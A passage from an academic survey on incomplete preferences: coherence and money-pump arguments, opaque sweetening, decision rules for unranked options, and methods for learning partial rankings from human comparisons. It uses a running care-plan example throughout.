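Petersen proves a limit to this effect. He sorts options into classes so that an agent can rank two options if and only if they are in the same class. However many choices the agent faces, the best option in each class remains open to it. But options fall into such classes only if comparability is transitive, and in the care example it is not. The badly run residential home, at (3, 4), is worse than both A and B, yet A and B are unranked. This limit therefore does not cover the woman's values. Petersen also proves a more modest result that does cover them, which is that her choice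 stays open among plans that are unranked against one another and that no other plan beats.

### Coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have often claimed more than Gustafsson does. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a traveller with circular preferences among cities wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. The essay presents this as an instance of "a large family of coherence theorems". According to Thornley, people usually take these theorems to show that unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to choose dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than some other available strategy.

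Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents with incomplete preferences are liable to avoidable losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives a utility function from axioms that include completeness, but it does not address losses. Money-pump arguments do, but they rest on premises such as Decision-Tree Separability, which cannot be proved mathematically. He also distinguishes the claim that rationality requires complete preferences from the claim that advanced artificial agents will have them. The second claim is a prediction, and it would be wrong if those agents followed a policy that accounts for options they have already refused.

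In the replies to *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic calls the title simply wrong and says that Thornley would need a more compelling case against completeness. The objection to the title is largely about what counts as a coherence theorem. The demand for a stronger case reverses the burden of proof, because Thornley needs only to show that the cited theorems assume completeness. The taxi example illustrates his point because it rules out circular preferences, which a partial ranking does not contain.

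A more recent essay, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026), points out that a utility function can depend on an agent's whole history of actions, not only on the final state of the world. Such a function could give "A, after giving up A+" a lower value than A alone, and an agent that maximised it would behave like one that remembers refused options. But if outcomes can include history, almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, so we learn little about an agent's ranking of care plans from knowing that it maximises one. Gustafsson blocks this move by counting two outcomes as different only if rationality permits a person not to be indifferent between them. He argues that rationality does not permit her to care whether she could have kept A+. Anyone who rejects separability is likely to disagree.

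### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth had once defended incomplete preferences. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he described an agent that will not trade an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. He saw nothing wrong with this, and modelled such agents as committees of "subagents", each with its own utility function and a veto over any change. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), he withdrew the claim. He now held that an agent with incomplete preferences follows a dominated strategy, and would do better by its own standards if it committed to more complete preferences.

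The care example shows how a commitment could help. Let two members of a committee use weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and let the woman's present plan be D, at (5.2, 5.2). A coin toss decides whether the adviser offers A or B in exchange. If he offers A, the first member vetoes it, because A is worth only 5.0 to that member. If he offers B, the second member vetoes it for the same reason. So she always keeps D. The expected values of the policies are as follows:

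| Policy | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both plans | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Accept only A | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Accept only B | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Accept either plan | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Both members would rather accept either plan than refuse both, so the vetoes produce a dominated policy. If the members bargain before the coin lands, each can agree to give up one veto if the other does the same.

This is a good argument against voting on each offer separately, but it does not show that an agent needs a complete ranking. An agent that compares whole policies will reject the first policy and still have three left, none of which is better than another. Petersen's rule already excludes every dominated course of action, so in his exchange with Wentworth he likewise asked for a commitment that the agent would prefer to following the rule.

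In this one problem, an agent that accepts either plan behaves like someone with a single weight anywhere between 0.44 and 0.56. An observer would need to see other choices to detect the gap in the agent's preferences.

### Opaque sweetening

The committee example depends on the assumption that an even chance of A or B is better than D, although neither A nor B is itself better than D. Such comparisons are controversial. The standard case comes from Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010). In the version below, B+ is a plan that scores (3, 9), and the woman must choose between two gambles on the same coin.

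| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A, at (8, 3) | B, at (3, 8) |
| Sweetened | B+, at (3, 9) | A+, at (9, 3) |

The sweetened gamble gives her the same chances as the plain one, but of A+ and B+, which are better than A and B respectively. Its expected value is 6.0 at every acceptable weight, against 5.5 for the plain gamble. But if the coin lands heads, she gets B+ instead of A, and if it lands tails, she gets A+ instead of B. Both pairs are unranked, so she knows in advance that the sweetened gamble will not give her a better plan than the plain one would have.

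Philosophers call such cases "opaque sweetening", and two principles conflict in them. Stochastic dominance requires the woman to prefer one gamble to another if it gives her the same chances of outcomes she prefers to the other's. Statewise Maximality permits her not to prefer a gamble if, however the coin lands, she does not prefer its outcome to the other's. Miriam Schoenfield, and separately Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield, defended versions of the second principle in 2014. Schoenfield argued that what matters is the value a choice will actually produce, and the woman is certain that the sweetened gamble will not produce more.

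Hare had also considered the argument that the woman may defer to her better-informed self. If she knew how the coin would land, she would not prefer the sweetened gamble, so she may lack that preference now. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that such deference fails in simpler cases. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives the reverse. Her informed self would certainly prefer one of them, but she should be indifferent before the toss. Similarly, suppose someone can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, and a correct bet wins one dollar while a wrong one loses ten. She knows that her informed self would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but she should still not bet. A defender of deference therefore has to explain why it works for the absence of a preference when it fails for these other attitudes.

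Francis and Gustafsson also consider the idea that a choice between gambles should serve only a person's preferences over final outcomes. One way to apply this idea is to ignore every state in which the gambles' outcomes are unranked and prefer the gamble that does better in the remaining states. This rule produces circular preferences, as in an example with three gambles and equally likely states.

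| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble has a better outcome than the second in state 1, and their outcomes in the other two states are unranked. In the same way, the second beats the third in state 2, and the third beats the first in state 3. Yet all three gambles offer the same chances of the same plans.

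Francis and Gustafsson prefer to count the considerations behind each outcome. In the opaque sweetening case, the plain gamble averages 5.5 on both independence and safety, while the sweetened gamble averages 6 on both. Everything the woman cares about favours the sweetened gamble, even though neither of its outcomes is better than the one it replaces. They also argue directly against Statewise Maximality from transitivity, the sure-thing principle and the assumption that reasoning from probabilities alone is legitimate at least when every outcome is ranked against every other.

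Their case is persuasive for values like hers, where two scores trade off at a constant rate. It is less clear for someone who denies that independence gained in one state can make up for independence lost in another.

### Negative Dominance

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, formulates a principle that sounds hard to deny: if a person prefers one lottery to another, she must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. In expected utility theory, the principle always holds when preferences are complete. If no outcome of the first lottery is better than any outcome of the second, then every outcome of the second is at least as good as every outcome of the first, so the second lottery is at least as good overall. This argument fails when preferences are incomplete, because an outcome that is not better than another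 may be neither worse than it nor equally good.

The coin flip between A and B violates the principle. It is worth 5.5 at every weight and D is worth 5.2, so the flip is better than D. But A is worth only 5.0 at a weight of 0.4, and B only 5.0 at 0.6, so neither is better than D. This ranking comes from the multi-utility rule for lotteries, which obeys the independence axiom. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence whenever preferences have gaps and the range of options is rich enough. He develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence.

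Someone who finds both principles compelling can treat the conflict as an argument for completeness. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, build such an argument by combining Negative Dominance with Personal Good, a principle that connects what is better for each person with what is better overall. In a case with two women who have the same values, one policy uses a coin to decide which of them gets A and which gets B. Under a second policy, both get A+ on heads and both get B+ on tails. The second policy is better for each woman, because it gives her an even chance of A+ or B+ rather than an even chance of A or B, so by Personal Good it is better overall. But if both get A+, one woman is better off than she would be with A, while the other gets A+ instead of B, and those two are unranked. The same is true if both get B+. Unless such a mixed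 result counts as better overall, the second policy is better even though none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first, which violates Negative Dominance.

Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural response for people who believe in gaps is to reject Negative Dominance, especially if they regard gaps as indeterminacy between complete rankings. The care example shows why rejecting it is easier on Broome's vagueness account. At every acceptable weight, at least one of A and B is worth 5.5 or more, so it is definitely true that one of them is better than D, though which one depends on the weight. On Chang's account, neither is better than D, so the preference for the coin flip needs another explanation.

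Rejecting the principle has a drawback for Schoenfield, Bales and his co-authors, and others who accept the argument from deference. They hold that the woman may decline a gamble if she is certain she won't prefer its outcome. She could therefore keep D, whereas the multi-utility rule requires her to prefer the flip.

Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance with a case about two jobs. The first pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The second gives an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays at a steady rate would prefer the first job, even if she does not prefer it to either possible outcome of the second. They think Negative Dominance makes people care about overall rankings for their own sake and neglect the money and holidays that the rankings are supposed to reflect.

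### Norms and the people a learner observes

Even a sound argument for completeness would concern how people ought to rank options, whereas a value learner starts from how they actually rank them. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition, which makes completeness a modest requirement. A calculator can work out any sum on request without storing every answer, and a person with complete preferences similarly need only be able to reach a ranking when she compares two options. Someone who carefully compares two care plans and still reaches no ranking lacks that disposition, and her values have a gap even if that makes her irrational.

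Requiring a complete ranking also would not tell the learner how to rank A and B. A weight of 0.4 puts B above A and a weight of 0.6 puts A above B, yet both give complete rankings that are immune to every money pump. Yudkowsky concedes in his essay that the reasoning about taxi rides likewise does not establish which city the traveller must prefer.

The arguments apply more directly to a learner that acts on the woman's behalf. The learner should not move her from A+ to B and then to A, but it can avoid this by keeping a record of the plans she could have had, without completing her ranking.

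The same record would help it interpret her choices. If she gives up A+ for B and then refuses A, she may prefer B to A, or she may only be avoiding a plan worse than one she gave up. If she accepts A, a learner that treats each exchange as a strict preference will conclude that she prefers A to B and B to A+. Since she also prefers A+ to A, it will wrongly infer that her preferences are circular, when she only lacks a preference between B and either A or A+.

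Questions about gambles carry a similar risk. Suppose the woman keeps D when offered an even chance of A or B. The gamble averages 5.5 on both scores and D has 5.2 on both, so no weight on independence, acceptable or not, can explain her choice. A learner that represents her values as a set of weights would have to attribute her refusal to a mistake or a dislike of risk, but she may instead accept Negative Dominance.

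## Choosing among unranked options

A family that cannot rank two care plans still has to choose one, and so does a system that acts for them. Benavoli and colleagues describe a decision-maker with a choice function, which takes a list of options and returns the acceptable ones. If the ranking is complete, the function returns more than one option only when the best ones tie. If the ranking has gaps, it may return several unranked options, and the system needs another way to choose one.

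### Four decision rules

Suppose the woman can have plan A, plan B or plan D, which scores 5.2 for both independence and safety. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases:

- Maximality: an option is acceptable if no other available option beats it at every acceptable weight.
- E-admissibility, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi: an option is acceptable if it has the highest value at one or more of the acceptable weights.
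- Worst-case value: choose the option whose lowest value across the weights is highest.
- Minimax regret: an option's regret at a given weight is the amount by which it falls short of the best available option at that weight. Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Value at 0.4 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.6 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
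| B | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.8 |

All three plans are maximal because no plan beats another at every weight. D beats A only at weights below 0.44 and beats B only above 0.56, while A and B each beat the other over half the range. Only A and B are E-admissible, because at every weight at least one of them beats D and is worth at least 5.5. D is the best plan by both worst-case value and minimax regret, although it is not E-admissible.

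### What the rules assume about the weights

Maximality needs only the partial ranking. It permits D because no single plan beats D at every weight, even though at each weight some plan or other does. E-admissibility also requires that a choice be best from at least one acceptable point of view. This requirement suits Broome's vagueness account better than Chang's. On Broome's account, it is definitely true that either A or B is better than D, while on Chang's neither is.

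Which options are E-admissible can also depend on details of the set of weights that don't affect the ranking. If a plan that scores (5.8, 5.8) replaces D, it is best at 0.5 for a woman who accepts every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. It is never best for a woman who accepts only 0.4 and 0.6, because B is worth 6.0 at 0.4 and A is worth 6.0 at 0.6. Both women would answer every pairwise comparison the same way, so a learner could find out whether the new plan is E-admissible only by asking which plans they would accept from a list of three or more.

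Worst-case value and minimax regret require values at different weights to be comparable. The ranking does not guarantee this, because the utility function for each weight has its own zero point and unit. Suppose we add nothing to the values at weight 0.4, 1 to every value at weight 0.6, and an amount that increases linearly with the weight in between. No ranking changes, but B is now worth 6.0 at every weight, while the lowest values of A and D are still 5.0 and 5.2. The worst-case rule therefore switches from D to B.

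Regret compares plans at the same weight, so adding a constant does not affect it, but changing the unit does. If we multiply the original functions by a factor that rises steadily from 1 at a weight of 0.4 to 2 at 0.6, the largest regret becomes 2.0 for B, 1.6 for D and 1.0 for A, so minimax regret favours A. The original verdicts for D are justified only if a point of value means the same at every weight. A learner that inferred its functions from comparisons needs other evidence for that assumption.

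Under minimax regret, adding a plan that the family will not choose can also change which plan they should choose. Suppose a fourth plan scores (10, 1), which is worth 4.6 at a weight of 0.4 and 6.4 at 0.6. The largest regret is now 1.0 for A, 1.2 for D and 1.4 for the other two plans, so the family should choose A instead of D.

If the family can also choose a lottery over the plans, all four rules reject D. As in the committee example, an even chance of A or B is worth 5.5 at every weight and beats D. It also has the highest worst-case value of any lottery over the three plans, and the smallest maximum regret, 0.5. But the woman will have to live with either A or B, and each is worth only 5.0 at one end of the range, so someone who chose D to avoid that result has no reason to find the lottery reassuring.

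### Picking, staying put and adding a criterion

The simplest way to settle on one acceptable option is to pick at random, but the system should leave out D. A random choice among all three plans has an expected value of 5.4 at every weight, compared with 5.5 for a random choice between A and B.

Random picking makes behaviour hard to interpret. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable options can look irrational to an observer, because she may pick at random and reverse her choice when offered the same options again.

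A person could instead pick a weight and keep using it, which protects her from losing out through a series of exchanges. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley discusses similar views, in which a person identifies with one of the complete rankings that her values allow. He rejects the principle that an option is permissible whenever no available option is better. He uses Brian Hedden's example of a person who adds $50 to one of two unranked holidays on Monday, then takes the other on Tuesday. She goes without the $50, which she could have added to the holiday she took.

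Keeping the status quo also avoids some losses. Truman Bewley, who traced gaps in preferences to uncertain beliefs, assumed that people leave their present position only for something better. A woman who follows this rule never exchanges A+ for B, so she cannot then exchange B for A. But two women with the same values may end up with different plans just because they started with different ones. The rule also doesn't settle the choice when the present plan is clearly the worst. If the woman lives in the badly run residential home, at (3, 4), A, B and D are all improvements, and she still has to choose among them.

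Another approach is to add a secondary criterion. Levi used worst-case value to choose among E-admissible options, although it does not separate A from B. Cost would usually separate them, but the order of the steps matters. Suppose A costs £2,000 a month, B £2,500 and A+ £3,000, and the family takes the cheaper plan whenever two plans are unranked. They would choose A over B and B over A+ because of the cost, and A+ over A because it is better, so their choices would form a cycle. They can avoid this by first removing A, because A+ is better, and then choosing the cheaper of the remaining two, B.

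A secondary criterion such as cost also needs a justification. If the woman cares about cost, it should have been part of the original comparison, and if she does not, the decision depends on someone else's interests.

### Whether a coin may decide

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that the right response depends on why the options are unranked. She holds that people who are uncertain may flip a coin, and compares their position to choosing between two black boxes. They may also flip a coin if the options are incomparable, because the choice is then outside the scope of rationality. If a vague concept makes it indeterminate which option to choose, they may sharpen the concept in any way they like. But if the options are on a par, she holds that flipping a coin is never "intrinsically" permissible. She means that the relation between the options never justifies it, though something external,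 such as saving time, might.

*Hard Choices* argues that when options are on a par, a person can instead commit to one of them by putting her will behind one of its features, which gives her a new reason to choose it. The woman in the care example might commit to living among her own things. She may then have most reason to choose A, although her earlier reasons did not favour it. Such a commitment is not a promise, and she can withdraw it later. She may also "drift", choosing a plan without committing to it, for instance because it takes the least effort. Chang considers drifting rational too, but thinks that commitments shape who a person is.

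Trivial choices are a problem for this view. Suppose you cannot decide between a weekend in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, and a slightly cheaper flight to either city would not settle it. By the small-improvement test the two trips are not equally good, yet it seems sensible to toss a coin. Chang does not exempt small choices, and her examples in *Hard Choices* include hairstyles and toaster ovens. *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell*, reports her applying the view to a choice between chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream.

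She can reply that a coin toss has an external justification, because it saves time. But tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona would seem no worse if you had the whole evening free to decide. The case for a coin toss seems to depend on how little is at stake, not on whether the trips are on a par. It is also unclear why she permits drifting but not a coin toss, since someone who drifts by accepting whatever haircut the salon is offering that day also lets an arbitrary fact decide.

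Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, tested whether people share Chang's intuition. They asked participants to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study, neither of which seemed better than the other. They then asked whether a 5% discount on one would make it better. They counted the original options as equally good for participants who said yes, and the choice as hard for those who said no. Finally, they asked whether flipping a coin would be an appropriate way to decide between the original options.

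| Choice | Accepted a coin toss, equally good options | Accepted a coin toss, hard choice |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 21 of 33 | 11 of 21 |
| Events | 18 of 24 | 11 of 14 |
| Courses of study | 14 of 25 | 15 of 29 |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant, but with groups this small, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. The stakes had a clear effect in another experiment, where 62 of 83 participants accepted a coin toss to decide which of two countries to live in for a year, compared with 39 of 78 when the stay was 25 years.

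These results count against the claim that people generally reject a coin toss in hard cases. They are weaker evidence against Chang, whose claim is about what people ought to do. Reuter and Messerli also did not ask participants to ignore external reasons such as saving time.

Tossing a coin seems most wrong when the stakes are high. The Uehiro Centre's *Hard choices, Fredkin's paradox and is ethics a waste of time* (2018), an Oxford blog post, gives the example of deciding by coin toss whether to end life-supporting treatment. It asks whether ethicists waste their time on such cases, which may be hard only because the outcomes are close in value. Its answer draws on Chang's view that an active choice acknowledges how special the values at stake are. But a family who believed there was a correct answer and could not discover it would presumably be just as reluctant to toss a coin, even though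 Chang permits a toss under uncertainty. This reluctance therefore does not show that the options are on a par.

Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, offers another explanation of why important choices call for thought. He imagines Mary, an academic who has advised many colleagues on early retirement and has always found that retiring and staying on were on a par. When she faces the choice herself, she has good evidence that either option is permissible, but it would be bizarre for her to choose without thinking. Tenenbaum doubts that Chang's theory explains what Mary would be thinking about. If Mary's existing reasons favoured committing to retirement, retirement would be better and the options would not be on a par. If she had to create reasons for the commitment, the same question would arise about those reasons.

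Tenenbaum's own explanation is that a rational person has to choose an option for the right reasons. Suppose Mary retires to spend more time with her family in Minnesota, having overlooked a new policy that would let her work from there. She could have had both the time with her family and a salary, so that reason doesn't justify retiring, though wanting to write a novel might have. The same reasoning applies to plan D. It offers less independence than A and less safety than B, so choosing it for either one alone is a mistake. It is defensible only as a way to get a fair amount of both. Tenenbaum accepts that some choices between unranked options require no deliberation, because the reasons for each option are already clear.

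This gives a system a reason not to toss a coin as soon as it finds that the care plans are unranked, even if Chang is wrong about parity. It should first check what each plan would involve and whether another plan would serve the same purpose better. If Chang is right, the system's set of weights can't show whether a coin toss is permitted, because the same set fits both parity and vagueness, and she permits a toss only for vagueness. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang also thinks that a machine might predict a person's commitment but cannot make it for them, which is a reason to hand the choice back to the woman.

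### Planning against an opponent

The care example involves a single choice, but a robot may have to plan a long series of actions when chance and other agents affect the result. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2025) presents a method for two players with exactly opposite preferences over goals that unfold over time, such as "deliver package 1 and never enter a no-go zone". The preferences may leave some of these goals unranked.

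A set of utility functions would turn the problem into a game with several objectives, which is computationally hard to solve. The method replaces the set with a single number for each outcome, called its rank. Outcomes that no other outcome beats have rank 0. Once these are removed, the outcomes that no remaining outcome beats have rank 1, and so on. The algorithm finds the lowest rank that a player can guarantee. It starts at rank 0 and checks whether some strategy leads to an outcome of that rank with probability one, whatever the opponent does. If not, it allows rank 1 as well, and continues until it finds such a strategy.

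Kulkarni and colleagues compare strategies by their least preferred outcomes. A strategy is "non-dominated almost-sure winning" if, whatever strategy the opponent uses, no alternative does better on this comparison. This resembles worst-case value, but the worst case is taken over chance and the opponent's moves, not over weights. The method uses only the ranking, so values don't need to be comparable between utility functions.

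In their drone example, drone A has ten rounds to deliver up to three packages on a five-by-five grid while drone B tries to stop it. Each move reaches the intended cell with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a neighbouring one. Drone A prefers delivering package 1 to delivering only package 2 or only package 3, and prefers delivering both 2 and 3 to delivering just one of them. The specification does not rank package 1 against packages 2 and 3 together. From three of the possible starting cells, drone B can prevent every delivery. Drone A should start from a cell where drone B cannot stop it from collecting packages, because from there it can guarantee an outcome of rank 0.

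A guarantee of rank 0 means that drone A will reach some outcome that no other outcome beats, but it does not determine which one. The guarantee is weaker at higher ranks, because a lower rank does not imply a better outcome. Suppose the options are plans A+, A and B, with rank 0 for A+ and B and rank 1 for A, and the badly run home, with rank 2. B has a lower rank than A only because A+ is on the list, although A and B are unranked against each other. Even if A+ were on the list but out of reach, the algorithm would still favour B over A.

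Kulkarni and colleagues also conclude that if both players use strategies of this kind, they are in a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can improve their worst case by changing strategy alone. Their proof relies on a lemma that an outcome's ranks for the two players always add up to the same total. The care plans are a counterexample. For an opponent with the opposite preferences, the home has rank 0, A and B have rank 1, and A+ has rank 2. The ranks sum to 2 for A+, A and the home, but only to 1 for B. The equilibrium result therefore needs a different proof, or a restriction on which outcomes may be unranked.

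## Learning a partial ranking from comparisons

Decision rules such as maximality and minimax regret start from a known partial ranking or set of weights. A value learner has to infer these from a person's answers, and what it can infer depends on which answers it accepts.

### What forced choice does to the data

In a forced choice, a person has to name a winner and cannot answer "unranked". Suppose the woman in the care example makes many forced choices. Each time, a weight drawn uniformly from between 0.4 and 0.6 comes to mind, and she names the plan worth more at that weight. A learner then fits the Bradley–Terry model to her choices, with each pair compared equally often.

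| Comparison | Actual wins for the first plan | Wins predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | 39% |
| A+ against B | 73% | 84% |
| A+ against A | 100% | 89% |

The best-fitting utilities are about 1.64 for A+, 0 for B and −0.45 for A. These put all three options on a single scale, which loses the preferential gap. The model also ranks B above A, although each won half of their comparisons.

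With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their overall share of wins. B sometimes beats A+ and A never does, so B ranks above A. If the data contained B+, at (3, 9), instead of A+, A would rank above B. The learned ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other plan is in the data. Drago and colleagues cite a general result of this kind from Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024). When answers depend on something the learner cannot observe, Bradley–Terry learning follows the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how well it does against all the others.

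The result of Benavoli and colleagues that forced choices can make a person look irrational rests on a model of how she chooses. She is rational and has two utility functions. If she has to choose between options that are incomparable to her, she draws a weight w from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve on the range from 0 to 1, with mean t and a large strength s. A larger s keeps the weight closer to t. If option x exceeds option y by Δ₁ on the first utility function and by Δ₂ on the second, then

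P(x over y) ≈ Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ), where τ² = t(1 − t)/s,

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The formula follows from the weighted difference Δ₂ + w(Δ₁ − Δ₂), which has mean tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂ and standard deviation approximately τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|. For large s the beta distribution is close to normal, which gives Φ. A common model of a person with one utility function who makes random errors has the same form, so the learner mistakes a rational person with two sets of values for a noisy one. Benavoli and colleagues use this result to study when a robot should defer to people.

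The noise varies from pair to pair. In the care example, t = 0.5 and s = 75 give about the same spread of weights as an even draw from 0.4 to 0.6. At a weight of 0.5, A+ is worth 0.5 more than either A or B, so a model with constant noise would predict that it wins equally often against both. But the noise is eleven times larger against B, because A+ has 6 more points of independence than B and 5 fewer of safety, while it differs from A by only one point of independence. A+ beats A practically every time and beats B about 78% of the time.

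Benavoli and colleagues call the current procedure for aligning AI systems "flawed from the start" because its data come from forced choices. But the uneven noise shows that even such data contain some evidence of a gap. A learner could look for pairs on which a person wavers more than the average difference in value would suggest. However, it would need many answers about each pair, and the noise could instead be uneven because people make fewer mistakes when they compare two plans that differ in only one respect.

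Experiments also suggest that forced choices make people less consistent. According to Drago and colleagues, Costa-Gomes and colleagues found in 2022 that people who could postpone a decision chose more consistently than people who had to decide. Greater consistency alone is weak evidence that preferences are incomplete, because people may also postpone close decisions between options they do rank. But a model with incomplete preferences also explained the choices and postponements better than a standard model of rational choice did.

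### Allowing ties

A simple remedy is to let people answer that neither option is better. Instead of splitting a tie into half a vote for each option, as Christiano and colleagues did, two older extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper assumed in 1967 that a judge cannot state a preference when the difference in utility is below some threshold. Davidson's model of 1970 has no sharp threshold:

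P(tie) = ν / (e^(δ/2) + e^(−δ/2) + ν),

where δ is the difference in utility and ν controls how often the person reports ties. A tie is most likely when δ is 0.

Training on tied pairs lowers the performance of standard direct preference optimization. Chen and colleagues used both models to extend the method in 2025, and Drago and colleagues report that the extended versions can be trained on tied pairs without this drop in performance. As of 2026, reward learning has no common practice for handling ties, and some methods still accept only binary labels.

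Models with a tie label can record answers that forced choice would distort, but they still put every option on one scale. Suppose the woman prefers A+ to A but reports no preference between B and either one. A single scale with a threshold can fit all three answers by placing B halfway between A and A+. The learner then ranks B above A, just as it did after forced choices.

Adding B+ shows the mistake. The woman prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, so u(A+) − u(A) and u(B+) − u(B) each exceed the threshold, and their sum exceeds twice the threshold. She reports no preference between A+ and B or between B+ and A, so u(A+) − u(B) and u(B+) − u(A) are each at most the threshold, and their sum is at most twice the threshold. But both sums equal u(A+) + u(B+) − u(A) − u(B), so no single scale with a constant threshold fits her answers.

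Benavoli and colleagues also discuss the threshold model, which they attribute to a person's limited ability to tell similar utilities apart. They distinguish this from incomparability that comes from several utility functions. If the woman's answers are reliable, the four plans can be used to test between these explanations. The test only requires that she can answer that she has no preference, so it doesn't need a separate label for "unranked".

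### Robust ordinal regression

Robust ordinal regression, a family of methods from research on decisions with several criteria, can leave options unranked. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) presented one version, called UTA-GMS. It takes pairwise comparisons among some of the options and fits an additive model, in which the value of an option is a sum of separate functions, one for each criterion.

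An older method, UTA, selects a single function of this kind. Its main drawback, according to *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015), is that a person's answers are usually compatible with many functions. UTA-GMS keeps them all and defines two relations:

- x is necessarily preferred to y if every compatible function gives x at least as high a value as y.
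- x is possibly preferred to y if at least one compatible function does.

The learner outputs a partial ranking called the necessary relation. It leaves two options unranked if neither is necessarily preferred to the other.

Each answer is a constraint on the functions. In the care example, where each function corresponds to a weight w on independence, two answers are enough to find the acceptable range:

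1. The woman says that plan A, at (8, 3), is at least as good as a plan that scores (5, 5). A gains 3 points of independence and loses 2 of safety, so 3w − 2(1 − w) ≥ 0, which means that w is at least 0.4.
2. She says that plan B, at (3, 8), is also at least as good as the plan that scores (5, 5). B gains 3 points of safety and loses 2 of independence, so 3(1 − w) − 2w ≥ 0, which means that w is at most 0.6.

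The surviving weights are those from 0.4 to 0.6. The learner leaves A and B unranked, although nobody asked the woman to compare them.

A computer can find the necessary relation by linear programming, which maximises a quantity under linear constraints. To test whether A is necessarily preferred to B, it finds the compatible function that favours B most. At a weight of 0.4, B is ahead by one point, so A is not necessarily preferred to B. In the reverse test, A is ahead by one point at a weight of 0.6, so B is not necessarily preferred to A either. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) solves such problems for every pair of options. The work grows quickly with the number of plans, because each ordered pair needs its own test and a hundred plans have 9,900 ordered pairs.

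The full set of compatible functions is usually infinite, so it is awkward to store or inspect. *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (2021) therefore looks for the smallest set of functions that reproduces the necessary relation and its unranked pairs. For the care plans, the functions for 0.4 and 0.6 are enough.

The form of the functions determines how far the answers generalise. The care example assumes a constant weight, so the woman's first answer also implies that a plan at (5, 3) is at least as good as one at (2, 5), since choosing it again gains 3 points of independence and loses 2 of safety. A general additive function allows a point of independence to matter less at the bottom of the scale than at the top, so her answer about A would leave (5, 3) and (2, 5) unranked. A more flexible model ranks fewer pairs from the same answers,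 but a rigid one may add rankings that she would reject.

The method also has no way to record a gap as an answer. If the woman says that A and B are unranked, she means that some acceptable weights favour A and others favour B. This describes the whole set of weights and rules out none of them, so it adds no constraint. Greco and colleagues expect the necessary and possible relations to converge as answers accumulate, which makes sense for a person with a complete ranking that the learner has not yet discovered. If the woman's values have a gap, the two relations should continue to differ however many questions she answers. The necessary relation alone does not show whether a gap comes from her values or from a question nobody asked.

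Forced choices cause more harm here than in a model with noise. One forced answer about A and B rules out half of the acceptable weights. If she picks A, the weight must be at least 0.5. If she later picks B over A+, the weight must be at most about 0.45, so no weight fits both answers. When she draws a new weight for each question, the two answers contradict each other about 14% of the time.

A learner can detect such a failure. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) describes a test that computes the largest margin by which a function can satisfy all the constraints. If the margin is not positive, no compatible function exists. But the test does not identify the cause. The woman may have made a mistake or switched between acceptable weights, or her values may not be additive. For example, safety might matter more to her when she has little independence. *Robust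 Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) extends the approach to values that interact in this way. A richer model can fit more answers, but two functions that fit all of them may still imply opposite preferences about other options.

### Learning from lists of acceptable options

A person can report a gap more directly by choosing more than one option. Benavoli and colleagues describe a learner that takes as input a series of lists of options, along with the options the person would accept from each list. It models her as having several hidden utility functions. In their main example, she accepts every E-admissible option, meaning every option that is best under at least one of those functions.

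Suppose the woman's two functions give the value of a plan at weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Offered A, A+ and B, she accepts B, which is best at 0.4, and A+, which is best at 0.6, and rejects A. Offered only A and B, she accepts both. The learner can therefore treat her acceptance of two plans as evidence of a trade-off, which a forced choice would have hidden.

The learner starts with a Gaussian process for the hidden functions instead of a formula for value. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar options tend to have similar values. Answers make some functions more probable and others less probable. Calculating the new distribution exactly is difficult, so the learner approximates it, then uses the result to predict the probability of each possible answer to a new list.

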